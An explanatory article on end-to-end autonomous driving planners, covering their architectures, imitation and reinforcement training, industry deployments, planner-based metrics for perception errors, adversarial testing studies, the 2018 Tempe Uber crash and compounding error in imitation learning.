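# End-to-end autonomous driving planners: why they are hard to make safe and what interpretability can add

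## What is an end-to-end driving planner?

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that takes in raw sensor data, usually camera images, and outputs the path a car will follow over the next few seconds. Engineers call the car it controls the ego vehicle and call the car's planned positions at set future times the trajectory. A controller then turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking, although some networks output those commands directly. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), defines these systems as programs that are differentiable all the way from sensor input to plan. Training can therefore use an error in the final plan to adjust every parameter, including those in the layers that process the pixels.

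The older design is the modular pipeline, in which separately built parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes data to the next in a fixed format.

### One pedestrian, two systems

Suppose a car approaches a zebra crossing at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. A woman stands near the right-hand kerb, half turned towards the road.

In a modular pipeline, the perception module processes sensor data into a record, which might show a pedestrian standing still one metre from the kerb and the size of the box around her. The prediction module uses that record to estimate possible futures, such as a 60% chance that she steps out within two seconds. The planning module, often a large set of hand-written rules, compares that probability with a threshold and outputs a trajectory that stops short of the crossing. The control module then calculates the braking. Chen and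 colleagues credit this design with being easy to interpret and debug, since an engineer can open the log after a bad stop and find the record that was wrong. But a record contains only the fields its designers defined. If no field describes which way the pedestrian's shoulders are turned, the planner never receives that information. If the detector's confidence falls just below its cut-off, the later modules receive no record of her at all.

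An end-to-end planner receives the same pixels. Its early layers turn them into features, which are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. Later layers combine the features with the route instruction and the ego status (the car's speed, acceleration and recent path), and the last layers output positions. The basic design doesn't require any of those numbers to stand for "pedestrian". The network can use a cue that nobody has named, such as the turn of a person's shoulders, if it helped to match what human drivers did in the training data. But if the car drives on instead of stopping for the person, the engineer has no detection record to check.

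### How the network learns

Most end-to-end planners are trained by imitation learning, in which engineers record human driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the human did. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate training example. For a situation $s$ in which the human took the action $a$, the network outputs $\pi(s)$, and training minimises the average of a loss $\ell(\pi(s), a)$ that grows with the gap between the two. Engineers don't have to define good driving, because the network learns from the recordings. For example, it learns to brake at the crossing because the recorded drivers braked for people who stood in a similar way.

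Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The network acts, a reward function adds points for progress and deducts them for collisions, and training makes the actions that earned points more likely. This takes far more data than imitation and a setting where dangerous mistakes are harmless, so Chen and colleagues found that almost all of the driving research was done in simulation. In the August 2024 revision of their survey, they knew of no planner trained end to end by reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation. They did find that a network first trained by imitation could benefit from reinforcement learning afterwards. Industry has since adopted the method. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the robotaxi company's driving model with rewards and penalties in its own simulator.

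### The main designs

The simplest design is direct regression, in which the last layer outputs one list of positions and is trained to match the recorded one. This works poorly when drivers respond differently to the same situation. If half of the recorded drivers stopped for someone at the kerb and half drove past, a squared-error loss is smallest for a path midway between the two, on which the car creeps onto the crossing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) say that trajectory scoring was developed because a single regressed path can't represent several reasonable ones.

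A scoring planner scores many candidate trajectories and selects the best. Some planners take the candidates from a fixed vocabulary computed in advance, while others generate new ones for every scene. Chen and colleagues also describe a related family that learns a cost for each part of a bird's-eye view of the scene and picks the sampled trajectory with the lowest cost. These planners are trained to give the human driver's path a lower cost than the alternatives.

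The planner that Gagvani and colleagues built is small enough to follow all the way through. A frozen, pretrained vision network turns one front-camera image into a 32-by-32 grid of features. Four seconds of past motion and the route intent (straight, left or right) go into a single vector, the query, and four transformer blocks mix image features into it. From the final query the network produces 50 candidates, each a sequence of controls covering five seconds in 20 steps. A simple model of motion rolls the controls out into positions. With speed $v$, heading $\theta$, yaw rate $\omega$ (how fast the heading turns) and a step $\Delta t$ of 0.25 seconds:

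$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos(\theta_t)\,\Delta t$$

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin(\theta_t)\,\Delta t$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega_t\,\Delta t$$

In their implementation the network outputs acceleration, and the speed at each step follows from it.

Take the crossing again, with invented numbers and only the first second. The car starts at the origin, heading along $x$ at 8 m/s. Candidate A holds that speed and bears left, away from the woman, at a yaw rate of 0.2 radians per second. Candidate B goes straight on and brakes, with speeds of 8, 7, 6 and 5 m/s over the four steps. For A, the first step gives $x = 8 \times 0.25 = 2.00$ metres and turns the heading to 0.05 radians. The second step adds $2\cos(0.05)$, or about 2.00 metres, forwards and $2\sin(0.05)$, or 0.10 metres, to the left. Carrying on in the same way:

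| Time | A: steady speed, bearing left | B: straight on, braking | Human driver's recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | (2.00, 0.00) | (2.00, 0.00) | (2.00, 0.00) |
| 0.50 s | (4.00, 0.10) | (3.75, 0.00) | (3.70, 0.00) |
| 0.75 s | (5.99, 0.30) | (5.25, 0.00) | (5.10, 0.00) |
| 1.00 s | (7.97, 0.60) | (6.50, 0.00) | (6.20, 0.00) |

The usual yardstick is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between planned positions $\hat{p}_t$ and recorded positions $p_t$ over the planning horizon:

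$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

For B the four distances are 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 metres, which average 0.125. For A they are 0, 0.31, 0.94 and 1.86, which average 0.78. A car on the road has no recording of the future to compare against, so the scoring part of the network has to predict each candidate's ADE from the query and the candidate's shape. If it predicts 0.70 for A and 0.20 for B, the planner chooses B because its score is lower, and the car brakes. During training, engineers do have the recording, and they adjust the scorer to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the true values. The score is therefore an estimate of how far a path strays from what a human would have done, and no term in it measures the distance to the pedestrian.

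On a set of rare driving situations that Waymo released for research, this planner reached an ADE of 1.40 metres, against 1.48 to 1.50 for three comparison models. On average, the path it selected ranked 16.7th of the 50 candidates by true ADE, and better paths were typically available. Gagvani and colleagues attribute most of the model's error to the choice among candidates.

Other designers keep separate stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them as one system. The standard example is UniAD, which won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2023. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (Lan and Hao, 2024) describes UniAD as having a separate transformer module for each perception and prediction task. The modules pass learned vectors to one another, and a planner at the end uses them to predict the car's future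 positions. An engineer can still read out tracked objects, a map and forecasts. The woman at the crossing would appear as a tracked person with a forecast path, and the planner would also receive the vector behind that forecast, which would include details that a bounding box leaves out. Chen and colleagues count such networks as fully end-to-end because the planning error still trains every part.

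Vision-language-action models begin with a large model pretrained on text and images, and produce both language and driving actions. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents an early relative, Waymo's research model EMMA, which is built on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes in camera images and text, including a route command such as "turn left" and a description of the car's recent motion in words and figures, and outputs the car's future positions. Such models are attractive because they have general knowledge that driving data rarely supplies. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lanes may be physically clear but the right response is to turn round or take another route. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), however, Waymo judges vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness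 to drive alone. Its own system uses such a model alongside a faster one that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data.

### Tests and levels

The ADE figures above come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned trajectory with a recording and never let the plan change what happens next. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay in which the traffic doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the planner's actions change the scene it receives next. If the car brakes for the woman at the crossing, the simulated driver behind has to brake too, and the next image comes from wherever the car has stopped.

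SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation by the human's role, not by how the system is designed or tested. At Level 2, the system assists with driving and a human must supervise it at all times. At Level 4, the system drives without a human within a defined domain, such as certain districts of a city. An end-to-end planner can run at either level.

### Why developers chose this design

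The modular pipeline's interfaces became a burden as systems grew. Waymo, which started with separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Hand-written planning rules also struggle to cover the variety of situations on the road. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI software at Tesla, gives the example of deciding whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Human drivers make such trade-offs without noticing, but a programmer would struggle to write them down.

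Joint optimisation addresses the mismatch between the goals of separate modules. In a modular system, engineers tune the detector for detection accuracy and the planner for safety and comfort, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, a gain in one may not help the other. Errors also compound from stage to stage. When the whole network is trained only on the final trajectory, its image layers learn to preserve the information that trajectory depends on. Sharing one network can also save computation, because several modules no longer have to process the same image.

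The remaining argument for a learned planner is that it may improve simply with more driving data and a larger network, whereas a rule base improves when somebody writes a better rule. Elluswamy said Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day. Waymo reports that its larger, consolidated models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. Both companies are describing their own products. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and say that the approach has the potential to improve in this way.

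### From a steering network to city streets

In 2016, Nvidia engineers trained a small convolutional network on graphics processors to turn front-camera images into steering commands, reviving an idea the ALVINN project had tried in 1988 with a camera and a laser range finder. Academic work then centered on the CARLA driving simulator, where the best score on the public leaderboard rose from 8.94 to 79.95 out of 100 within a few years, according to Chen and colleagues. Part of the gain came from training a student network to copy a teacher with direct access to the simulator's ground truth, and part came around 2021 from transformer networks that combined data from several sensors. In 2023, UniAD combined mapping, tracking and prediction in one network designed around planning. The approach reached a mass-market product in early April 2024, when VSI Labs analysts, writing for MarkLines, found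 a message on their Tesla's screen stating that version 12 of its driving software had moved city-street driving to "a single end-to-end neural network" and replaced 300,000 lines of C++ code.

### Who runs what in late 2026

Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, makes the most sweeping claim. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the approach in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* as replacing the whole stack with one end-to-end neural network, and Wayve (2026) describes its "AV2.0" technology as "based on end-to-end AI". The company says it needs neither traditional high-definition maps nor hand-coded rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026). Wayve and Uber opened rides to the London public on 3 September 2026. The service has safety authorisation for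 15 vehicles and a human operator behind the wheel, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, so it is not yet Level 4. During a demonstration two days before the launch, the operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben.

Tesla's end-to-end software is by far the most widely used in privately owned cars. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). FSD is a Level 2 product. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, its features require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. Tesla began releasing version 15 to US customers on 21 November 2026 and announced it as an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", as quoted in *Tesla FSD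 v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

It is harder to tell how literally to take "end-to-end", because Tesla has not published its architecture. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (December 2025), a Tesla speaker, Kurek, described models that control the company's robots, including wheeled ones, "in an end-to-end pixels-to-actuation fashion". Other evidence suggests more internal structure. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page still lists networks that detect objects, label image regions and estimate depth for each camera. The release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list a vision encoder, trained on millions of internet videos and shared with Tesla's humanoid robot, and a separate learned navigation model that for now covers only the start and end of a trip. All of this would fit a jointly trained network with perception outputs,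 closer to UniAD than to Nvidia's 2016 steering network, but this is an inference.

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in six US metropolitan areas, often in a small part of the city and mostly at low speed, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, every vehicle has a safety driver. In Texas, Tesla's authorised driverless fleet has 362 Model Y cars and 449 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Elluswamy has said that version 15 gives customers the same software as the robotaxis, but that private cars would still have to join Tesla's geofences and fleet management before any could run without a driver. The same planner can therefore be used in both a Level 2 car and a driverless taxi.

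Lan and Hao describe two Nvidia planners from 2023 that build a tree of possible ego trajectories, predict how other vehicles would respond to each, and score the branches. Both take other vehicles' tracks as input instead of pixels, so they are learned but not end-to-end by Chen and colleagues' definition. Nvidia's later Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model. Published research is not proof of what runs in customers' cars, whether the supplier is Nvidia or a Chinese company. Lan and Hao's account of the Chinese suppliers ends in 2023, when Momenta was promising fully end-to-end driving by 2025 and had shown its design only in a workshop talk. Horizon Robotics had a hybrid in which a network produced a heat map for planning and a separate solver turned it into a safe and comfortable path. Chinese technology has since reached Europe, where Pony.ai supplies a supervised service in Zagreb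 and Baidu plans one in London with Lyft for 2027, but the existence of these services is little evidence of how their networks are designed.

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and its engineers argue against what they call pure end-to-end systems, which turn raw pixels straight into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate. Yet Waymo's own system meets Chen and colleagues' definition of end-to-end, because its components exchange learned vectors and the training signal flows back through all of them. The network also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a graph of the road, and it takes camera images, lidar, radar and high-definition maps as inputs. Engineers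 train very large versions of the model, then distil them into smaller ones that fit on the car's computer. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and Waymo calls that layer "non-negotiable" for Level 4.

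## Do planning errors matter more than perception errors?

Waymo's onboard safety layer checks trajectories. One argument for this is that only the trajectory moves the car. A perception error (a missed, invented or misplaced object, lane or signal) can therefore do harm only by changing the plan. If a detector misses a parked van but the planned path is the same as it would have been with the van in view, the miss does no harm. A planning error, which is a trajectory that is unsafe or unlawful in the actual scene, can do harm even when perception was perfect, as when a system detects a cyclist but plans a path without accounting for her.

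Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to end-to-end planners in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*. They argue that engineers should judge risk from the planner's own behaviour, because planners don't always fail in dangerous scenes and can make unsafe decisions in scenes that look harmless.

The argument is about how a driving system causes harm. It would take data to determine how often the system plans badly despite perceiving the scene correctly, and whether those plans kill more people than plans made after it fails to detect a pedestrian.

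### Two errors of one metre

Engineers usually grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that humans have drawn. The standard score, mean average precision (mAP), falls when the detector misses objects or invents them. nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, ranks detectors by a broader figure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, give it as

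$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{mAP} + \frac{1}{|TP|}\sum_{mTP \in TP}\bigl(1 - \min(1, mTP)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $TP$ is a set of error measures, such as position error and heading error, and each $mTP$ is the average of one measure over the objects the detector found.

Suppose a car 2 metres wide is driving straight ahead at 10 m/s, so it will sweep a strip reaching 1 metre to either side of its centre line. The detector places nine of the ten other cars in the scene exactly and the tenth 1 metre too far to the right.

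If the tenth car is in a car park 25 metres from the road, the error does not affect the plan. But suppose the car has stopped 20 metres ahead, half out of the lane, with its left side 0.4 metres to the right of the ego vehicle's centre line. It blocks 0.6 metres of the strip, so a correct plan would brake or steer round it. The detector instead places its left side 1.4 metres from the centre line, 0.4 metres clear of the strip. The planner therefore sends the ego vehicle straight on, and the two cars collide two seconds later.

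NDS is the same in both cases because its formula includes no term for the ego vehicle's path. The average position error is 0.1 metres in both. mAP is also the same, because the benchmark matches boxes by the distance between them, which is one metre in both scenes.

### Grading a detector by the plans it leads to

Philion and colleagues proposed using a planner to decide which errors count. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It takes a map and two seconds of object boxes, and for each future time step it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of the surrounding area. To grade a detector, engineers run the planner twice on the same scene, once with the human-drawn boxes and once with the detector's, and measure how far the two predictions differ. The result is the planning KL-divergence (PKL):

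$$\mathrm{PKL}(A) = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*_{\le t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s_{\le t}))\bigr)$$

In this formula, $A$ is the detector, $s$ the sensor data, $o^*$ the true objects, $x$ the car's position and $p_\theta$ the planner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P_i \log(P_i/Q_i)$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In practice, according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), the sum runs up to four seconds ahead, and engineers report the mean and median over a dataset.

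For the two cars above, suppose the planner chooses only between braking and carrying on, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it receives the true boxes. If the detector misplaces the car in the car park, the probabilities don't change, so the divergence is zero. If it misplaces the stopped car ahead, they might become 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.15.

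On real scenes, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from the ground-truth boxes. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed roughly the same. In the worst output by PKL from MEGVII, then a leading detector, a phantom object directly in front of the ego vehicle made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, so the planner predicted that the ego vehicle would stop instead of continuing. MEGVII's best output by PKL included several phantom pedestrians on the pavement, which had no effect on a car waiting at a light. Philion and colleagues note that a taxi looking for its passenger would need to detect pedestrians there accurately, and they don't recommend PKL as the only measure.

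They then showed online workers 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. The workers' choice matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is some support for the measure, but the errors were synthetic, and some workers' comments suggested they hadn't understood the task.

Planner-based grading can change which detector ranks higher. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the original PKL paper, rescored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 over all entries, but only 0.47 among the competitive ones, those with an mAP above 0.45. At intersections, PKL got worse for all three detectors they studied closely, although mAP barely changed. At night the two measures moved in opposite directions. MEGVII's mAP fell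 from 0.53 to 0.37, but its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 (lower is better). Guo and colleagues suggest that quieter streets may make planning easier. If so, a good PKL at night partly reflects light traffic and isn't evidence that the detector works well in the dark.

The planner inside PKL is also crude. The position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the true one. It receives no route, so at a junction it may have no information about whether the car is meant to turn. The calculation also assumes that other road users don't react during the planning window. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which extends the idea from detecting objects to predicting their movements, avoids KL-based measures because they assume that the controller or the data is meaningfully random. A planner that always outputs one path doesn't meet that assumption.

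### From a changed plan to a costly one

PKL measures how much the plan changes, but a large change can be harmless and a small one can cause a collision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes a phantom traffic cone that sends a car on a long detour. In another of its scenes, an error in a cone's position moves the path only slightly, but the car hits the cone.

Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, therefore look at the reasons for the planner's choice. They treat it as maximising expected utility. Each action $a$ has a utility $U(s,a)$ in each possible state of the world $s$, perception supplies the probabilities of those states, and the planner picks

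$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[U(S,a)\right]$$

Their main example is a car 2 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide, with a cone somewhere on a line across the road. Let $x$ be the cone's position in metres, measured from the middle of the car's path. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the car's path ($x$ between −1 and 1) and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is actually between −3 and −2, well clear of the car, so driving on has an expected utility of 0 and is the better choice. But the perception system places the cone between −1 and 0, which lowers the expected utility of driving on to −10, so the car brakes hard for a cone it would have passed safely.

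Li and Yang then split the perception error into a part that affects this choice and a part that doesn't. Let $\Delta U$ be the utility of driving on minus the utility of braking. It equals −5 when the cone is in the path and 5 elsewhere. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the perceived probability density of the cone's position minus the true one, which is 1 between −1 and 0, −1 between −3 and −2, and 0 elsewhere. The planner's preference for driving on changes by the inner product of the two, found by multiplying them and adding up over the width of the road:

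$$\langle \Delta\mu, \Delta U \rangle = (1)(-5) + (-1)(5) = -10$$

The preference started at 5, so it ends at −5 and the decision flips. Geometrically, only the component of $\Delta\mu$ that lies along $\Delta U$ can change the decision. Li and Yang call it the planning-critical error and call the rest the planning-invariant error. The planning-critical share of the squared error is

$$\frac{\langle \Delta\mu, \Delta U \rangle^2}{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2\,\lVert\Delta U\rVert^2} = \frac{100}{2 \times 150} = \frac{1}{3}$$

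The other two-thirds has no effect on the choice. A bigger mistake can have no effect. If the perception system had placed the cone on the far side of the road, between 2 and 3, it would have been wrong by five metres instead of two, but the inner product would be $5 - 5 = 0$ and the car would drive on as it should.

When there are more than two actions, Li and Yang compare the best action with each alternative and report the largest loss of preference. They tested this score on the planner and detector that QCraft runs on its own vehicles. In one scene, a phantom object caused a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −76.4 m/s³, against a usual limit of about −1, but PKL showed only a mild change in the plan. Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes in which the measures disagreed. They agreed with Li and Yang's score rather than PKL 61% of the time, and rather than NDS 82%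 of the time. In the same tests, NDS tended to rise throughout the detector's 15 rounds of training, but neither planner-based score improved significantly after the seventh.

Both measures have the same weakness because they rely on the planner to judge perception errors. If the planner gives little weight to cyclists, a detector that misses them will lose few points. Li and Yang accept that engineers must verify the planner before using it for this, and that scores from different planners aren't comparable. The measures can show which perception errors affect a given planner, but not whether the others should affect it too.

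### High scores and unsafe plans

If errors differ so much in their effects, a detector with an excellent score might still cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases by testing two modular planners in the CARLA simulator. One optimises its trajectory and was tested on overtaking a stationary vehicle, turning left and turning right. The other follows a path with a standard car-following rule and was tested on two lane-following tasks. To make the test fair, they built a statistical model of the errors of BEVFusion, a strong camera-and-lidar detector, and tuned the system until 100 random samples of those errors caused no collisions in any scenario.

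The researchers then searched for perception errors that did cause collisions. The search begins by hiding one vehicle for the whole run. If that causes a collision, the search shortens the time the vehicle is hidden until it is barely long enough to cause one. Next, it makes small random changes, restoring detections and adding slight errors in position and heading. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

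For the left turn, the search found a crash with an NDS of 0.98 out of 1, with 389 correct detections, one missed detection and an average position error of 6 centimetres. In the overtaking scenario, it caused a crash with two missed detections out of 341 and added position errors averaging 21 centimetres. Causing a crash was much harder in the simplest task, following a car at constant speed, where the search's best result still had 148 missed detections and an NDS of 0.81. Most of the crashes had an NDS above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on held-out real data.

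It is much harder to say how often this would happen on a road. The individual sequences were fairly likely under the error model. However, when Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to them, the crashes quickly disappeared while the perception scores stayed high. Each failure depends on a particular combination of errors at a particular moment, and the researchers could not show whether the total probability of such combinations was too high or acceptably low. Still, the result rules out safety arguments that treat a high detection score as a guarantee of a safe plan.

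Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *EMPERROR*, using a learned planner and real driving data. The planner is a transformer trained by imitation. It takes object boxes, a map, the car's speed and a route command, and outputs a three-second trajectory. They trained a second network to imitate the mistakes of each of three camera-based detectors, including phantom objects and errors that affect a whole group of cars. They then searched the plausible mistakes this network could generate for ones that made the planned path hit something. The table gives the percentage of nuScenes scenes in which this happened.

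| Detector | Detector's actual output | Typical imitated errors | Worst plausible errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

For BEVFormer, the search raised the collision rate 85% above the rate from typical imitated errors. Hanselmann and colleagues found that the successful attacks on DETR3D were about as large as that detector's real errors in the same scenes, or smaller. Many of the attacks made the car accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the amount of straight-ahead driving in the training data.

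The final column shows a worst case rather than a forecast, because the search had several attempts at every scene. The test was also open-loop, so a "collision" means only that the planned path overlaps with another road user's recorded position.

Neither study clearly shows that planning errors are more dangerous than perception errors. In both, the researchers introduced the faults in the planner's input. The crash found by Sadeghi and colleagues would not have happened with correct input, but a more robust planner would also have avoided it despite a 6-centimetre error, so neither fault can be singled out as the cause.

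### The crash in Tempe

A real crash raises the same difficulty. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a modular driving system and a human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

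The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact that killed her. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), so she was roughly 100 metres away, and a hard stop from that speed takes about 30 metres. The system made a perception error by classifying her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian.

The classification errors led to a failure to predict Herzberg's path. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, each change of label made the system treat her as a new object, so it lost the record of where she had been and couldn't calculate that her path would cross the car's. While she was labelled an "unknown object", it assumed she was standing still. Fortune (2019) reported that the investigators also found that "the system design did not include a consideration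 for jaywalking pedestrians". A system that kept the record of her movement when her label changed could have predicted her path even if it never settled on a label. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it didn't make an emergency stop. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. In those cases it relied on the operator, who was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds would have cut that to about 20 mph. The NTSB found that this design choice had increased the risks of testing on public roads.

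Planner-based measures can have a similar blind spot. In one of Li and Yang's tests, a car travelling at 14 m/s fails to detect a stationary obstacle. For a car with gentle brakes, their score ranks a miss at 30 metres as worse than one at 20 metres, because at 20 metres the car would have crashed even if it had detected the obstacle. But detecting the obstacle at 20 metres would still have let the car brake and hit it more slowly. The score reflects this only if the planner's utility function assigns a higher value to slower impacts.

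The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The Tempe crash also suggests that perception and planning errors both matter. A correct and stable label might have saved Herzberg, but the sensors had detected her in time and the system failed to turn that detection into a safe plan.

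### When there is no boundary

Investigators could trace the Tempe failure because Uber's system recorded labels and tracks. The measures above also need perception outputs that are separate from the planner. PKL compares two sets of boxes, and Li and Yang compare two descriptions of the world. Sadeghi and colleagues explicitly exclude end-to-end systems, and Hanselmann and colleagues leave extending their work to the internal features of jointly trained networks for future research.

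A basic end-to-end planner may have no boundary between perception and planning. If the network drives on at the zebra crossing, its early layers may have failed to encode the woman at the kerb, or its later layers may have given that information too little weight. Joint training doesn't require perception to end at any particular layer. And if the image layers retain no trace of a car in a distant car park because it has no bearing on the trajectory, it would be odd to call that an error.

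Checking the readable outputs of a network such as UniAD only partly separates perception errors from planning errors, because the planner also receives learned vectors. These vectors can lack a detail the planner needs even when an object's bounding box is correct, or contain enough information for a safe plan when the box is wrong.

A planning error is still easy to define in such a network, because the definition refers only to the trajectory and the actual scene. But this definition also covers every perception error that leads the car into a collision. Tempe counts as a planning error, for example, because the Uber car's path was unsafe in the actual scene, regardless of how the system had classified Herzberg. "Planning errors matter more" is then true by definition and doesn't help engineers decide what to fix. To make it a factual claim, researchers would have to compare the number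 of crashes in which perception was right and the plan was wrong with the number in which a perception error led to the bad plan. They can't get those numbers from the attack studies, which were designed to find failures, or from Tempe, which is one crash with faults at several stages.

The claim that planning errors matter more is defensible only as a rule for weighing errors. A perception error is as serious as the harm it can cause through the plan, and its size in metres is a poor guide to that harm. Engineers need to judge the harm by what would happen on the road, not only by how the planner scores outcomes. If the planner gives too little weight to cyclists, its scores will understate the errors that endanger them. Engineers can apply the same standard to an end-to-end network without deciding which layer was at fault. They can alter the input, for example by hiding the woman at the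 crossing, and check whether the new trajectory is more dangerous than the old one.

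## Why does a planner trained on human driving fail on the road?

During imitation learning, every camera image comes from a position a human driver steered the car into, but on the road, the planner's own trajectory determines where the next image comes from. This mismatch, called distribution shift, lets small steering errors build up, and a cue that predicted human actions well in the recordings can become useless or dangerous. The recordings also contain few emergencies, so a planner may have almost nothing to imitate when a mistake would do the most harm.

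### How small errors build up

Suppose the planner steers slightly too far to the right on its way to the zebra crossing. The car is now ten centimetres closer to the kerb than most human drivers would have been. The training data contains fewer images from that position, so the network's output is a little less reliable. Its next error may take the car further off course, until the camera images resemble nothing in the training data. The recordings contain few examples of steering back, because good drivers rarely drift towards a kerb.

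In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a limit on how much damage this can do. In their analysis, a drive has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the planner would choose a different action from the human at step $t$ of a human drive, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the drive.

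Until its first mistake, the planner has done exactly what the human would have done, so it is still in a state that the human would have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that mistake, assume the worst, which is that the car never recovers and every remaining step costs 1. There are never more than $T$ of those steps, so a first mistake at step $t$ adds at most $\varepsilon_t T$ to the expected cost. The $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$, so with $J(\pi)$ as the planner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ as the human's,

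$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $T$ is 100, the extra cost can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, equivalent to ten steps at the maximum cost. Doubling the length of the drive raises the limit to 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do reach this limit. For example, a planner might have a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards, which averages 0.001 per step over 100 steps. If that mistake ruins the whole drive, the expected extra cost is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. If the chance of a mistake is instead 0.001 at every step and the car still never recovers, the expected extra cost is about 4.9.

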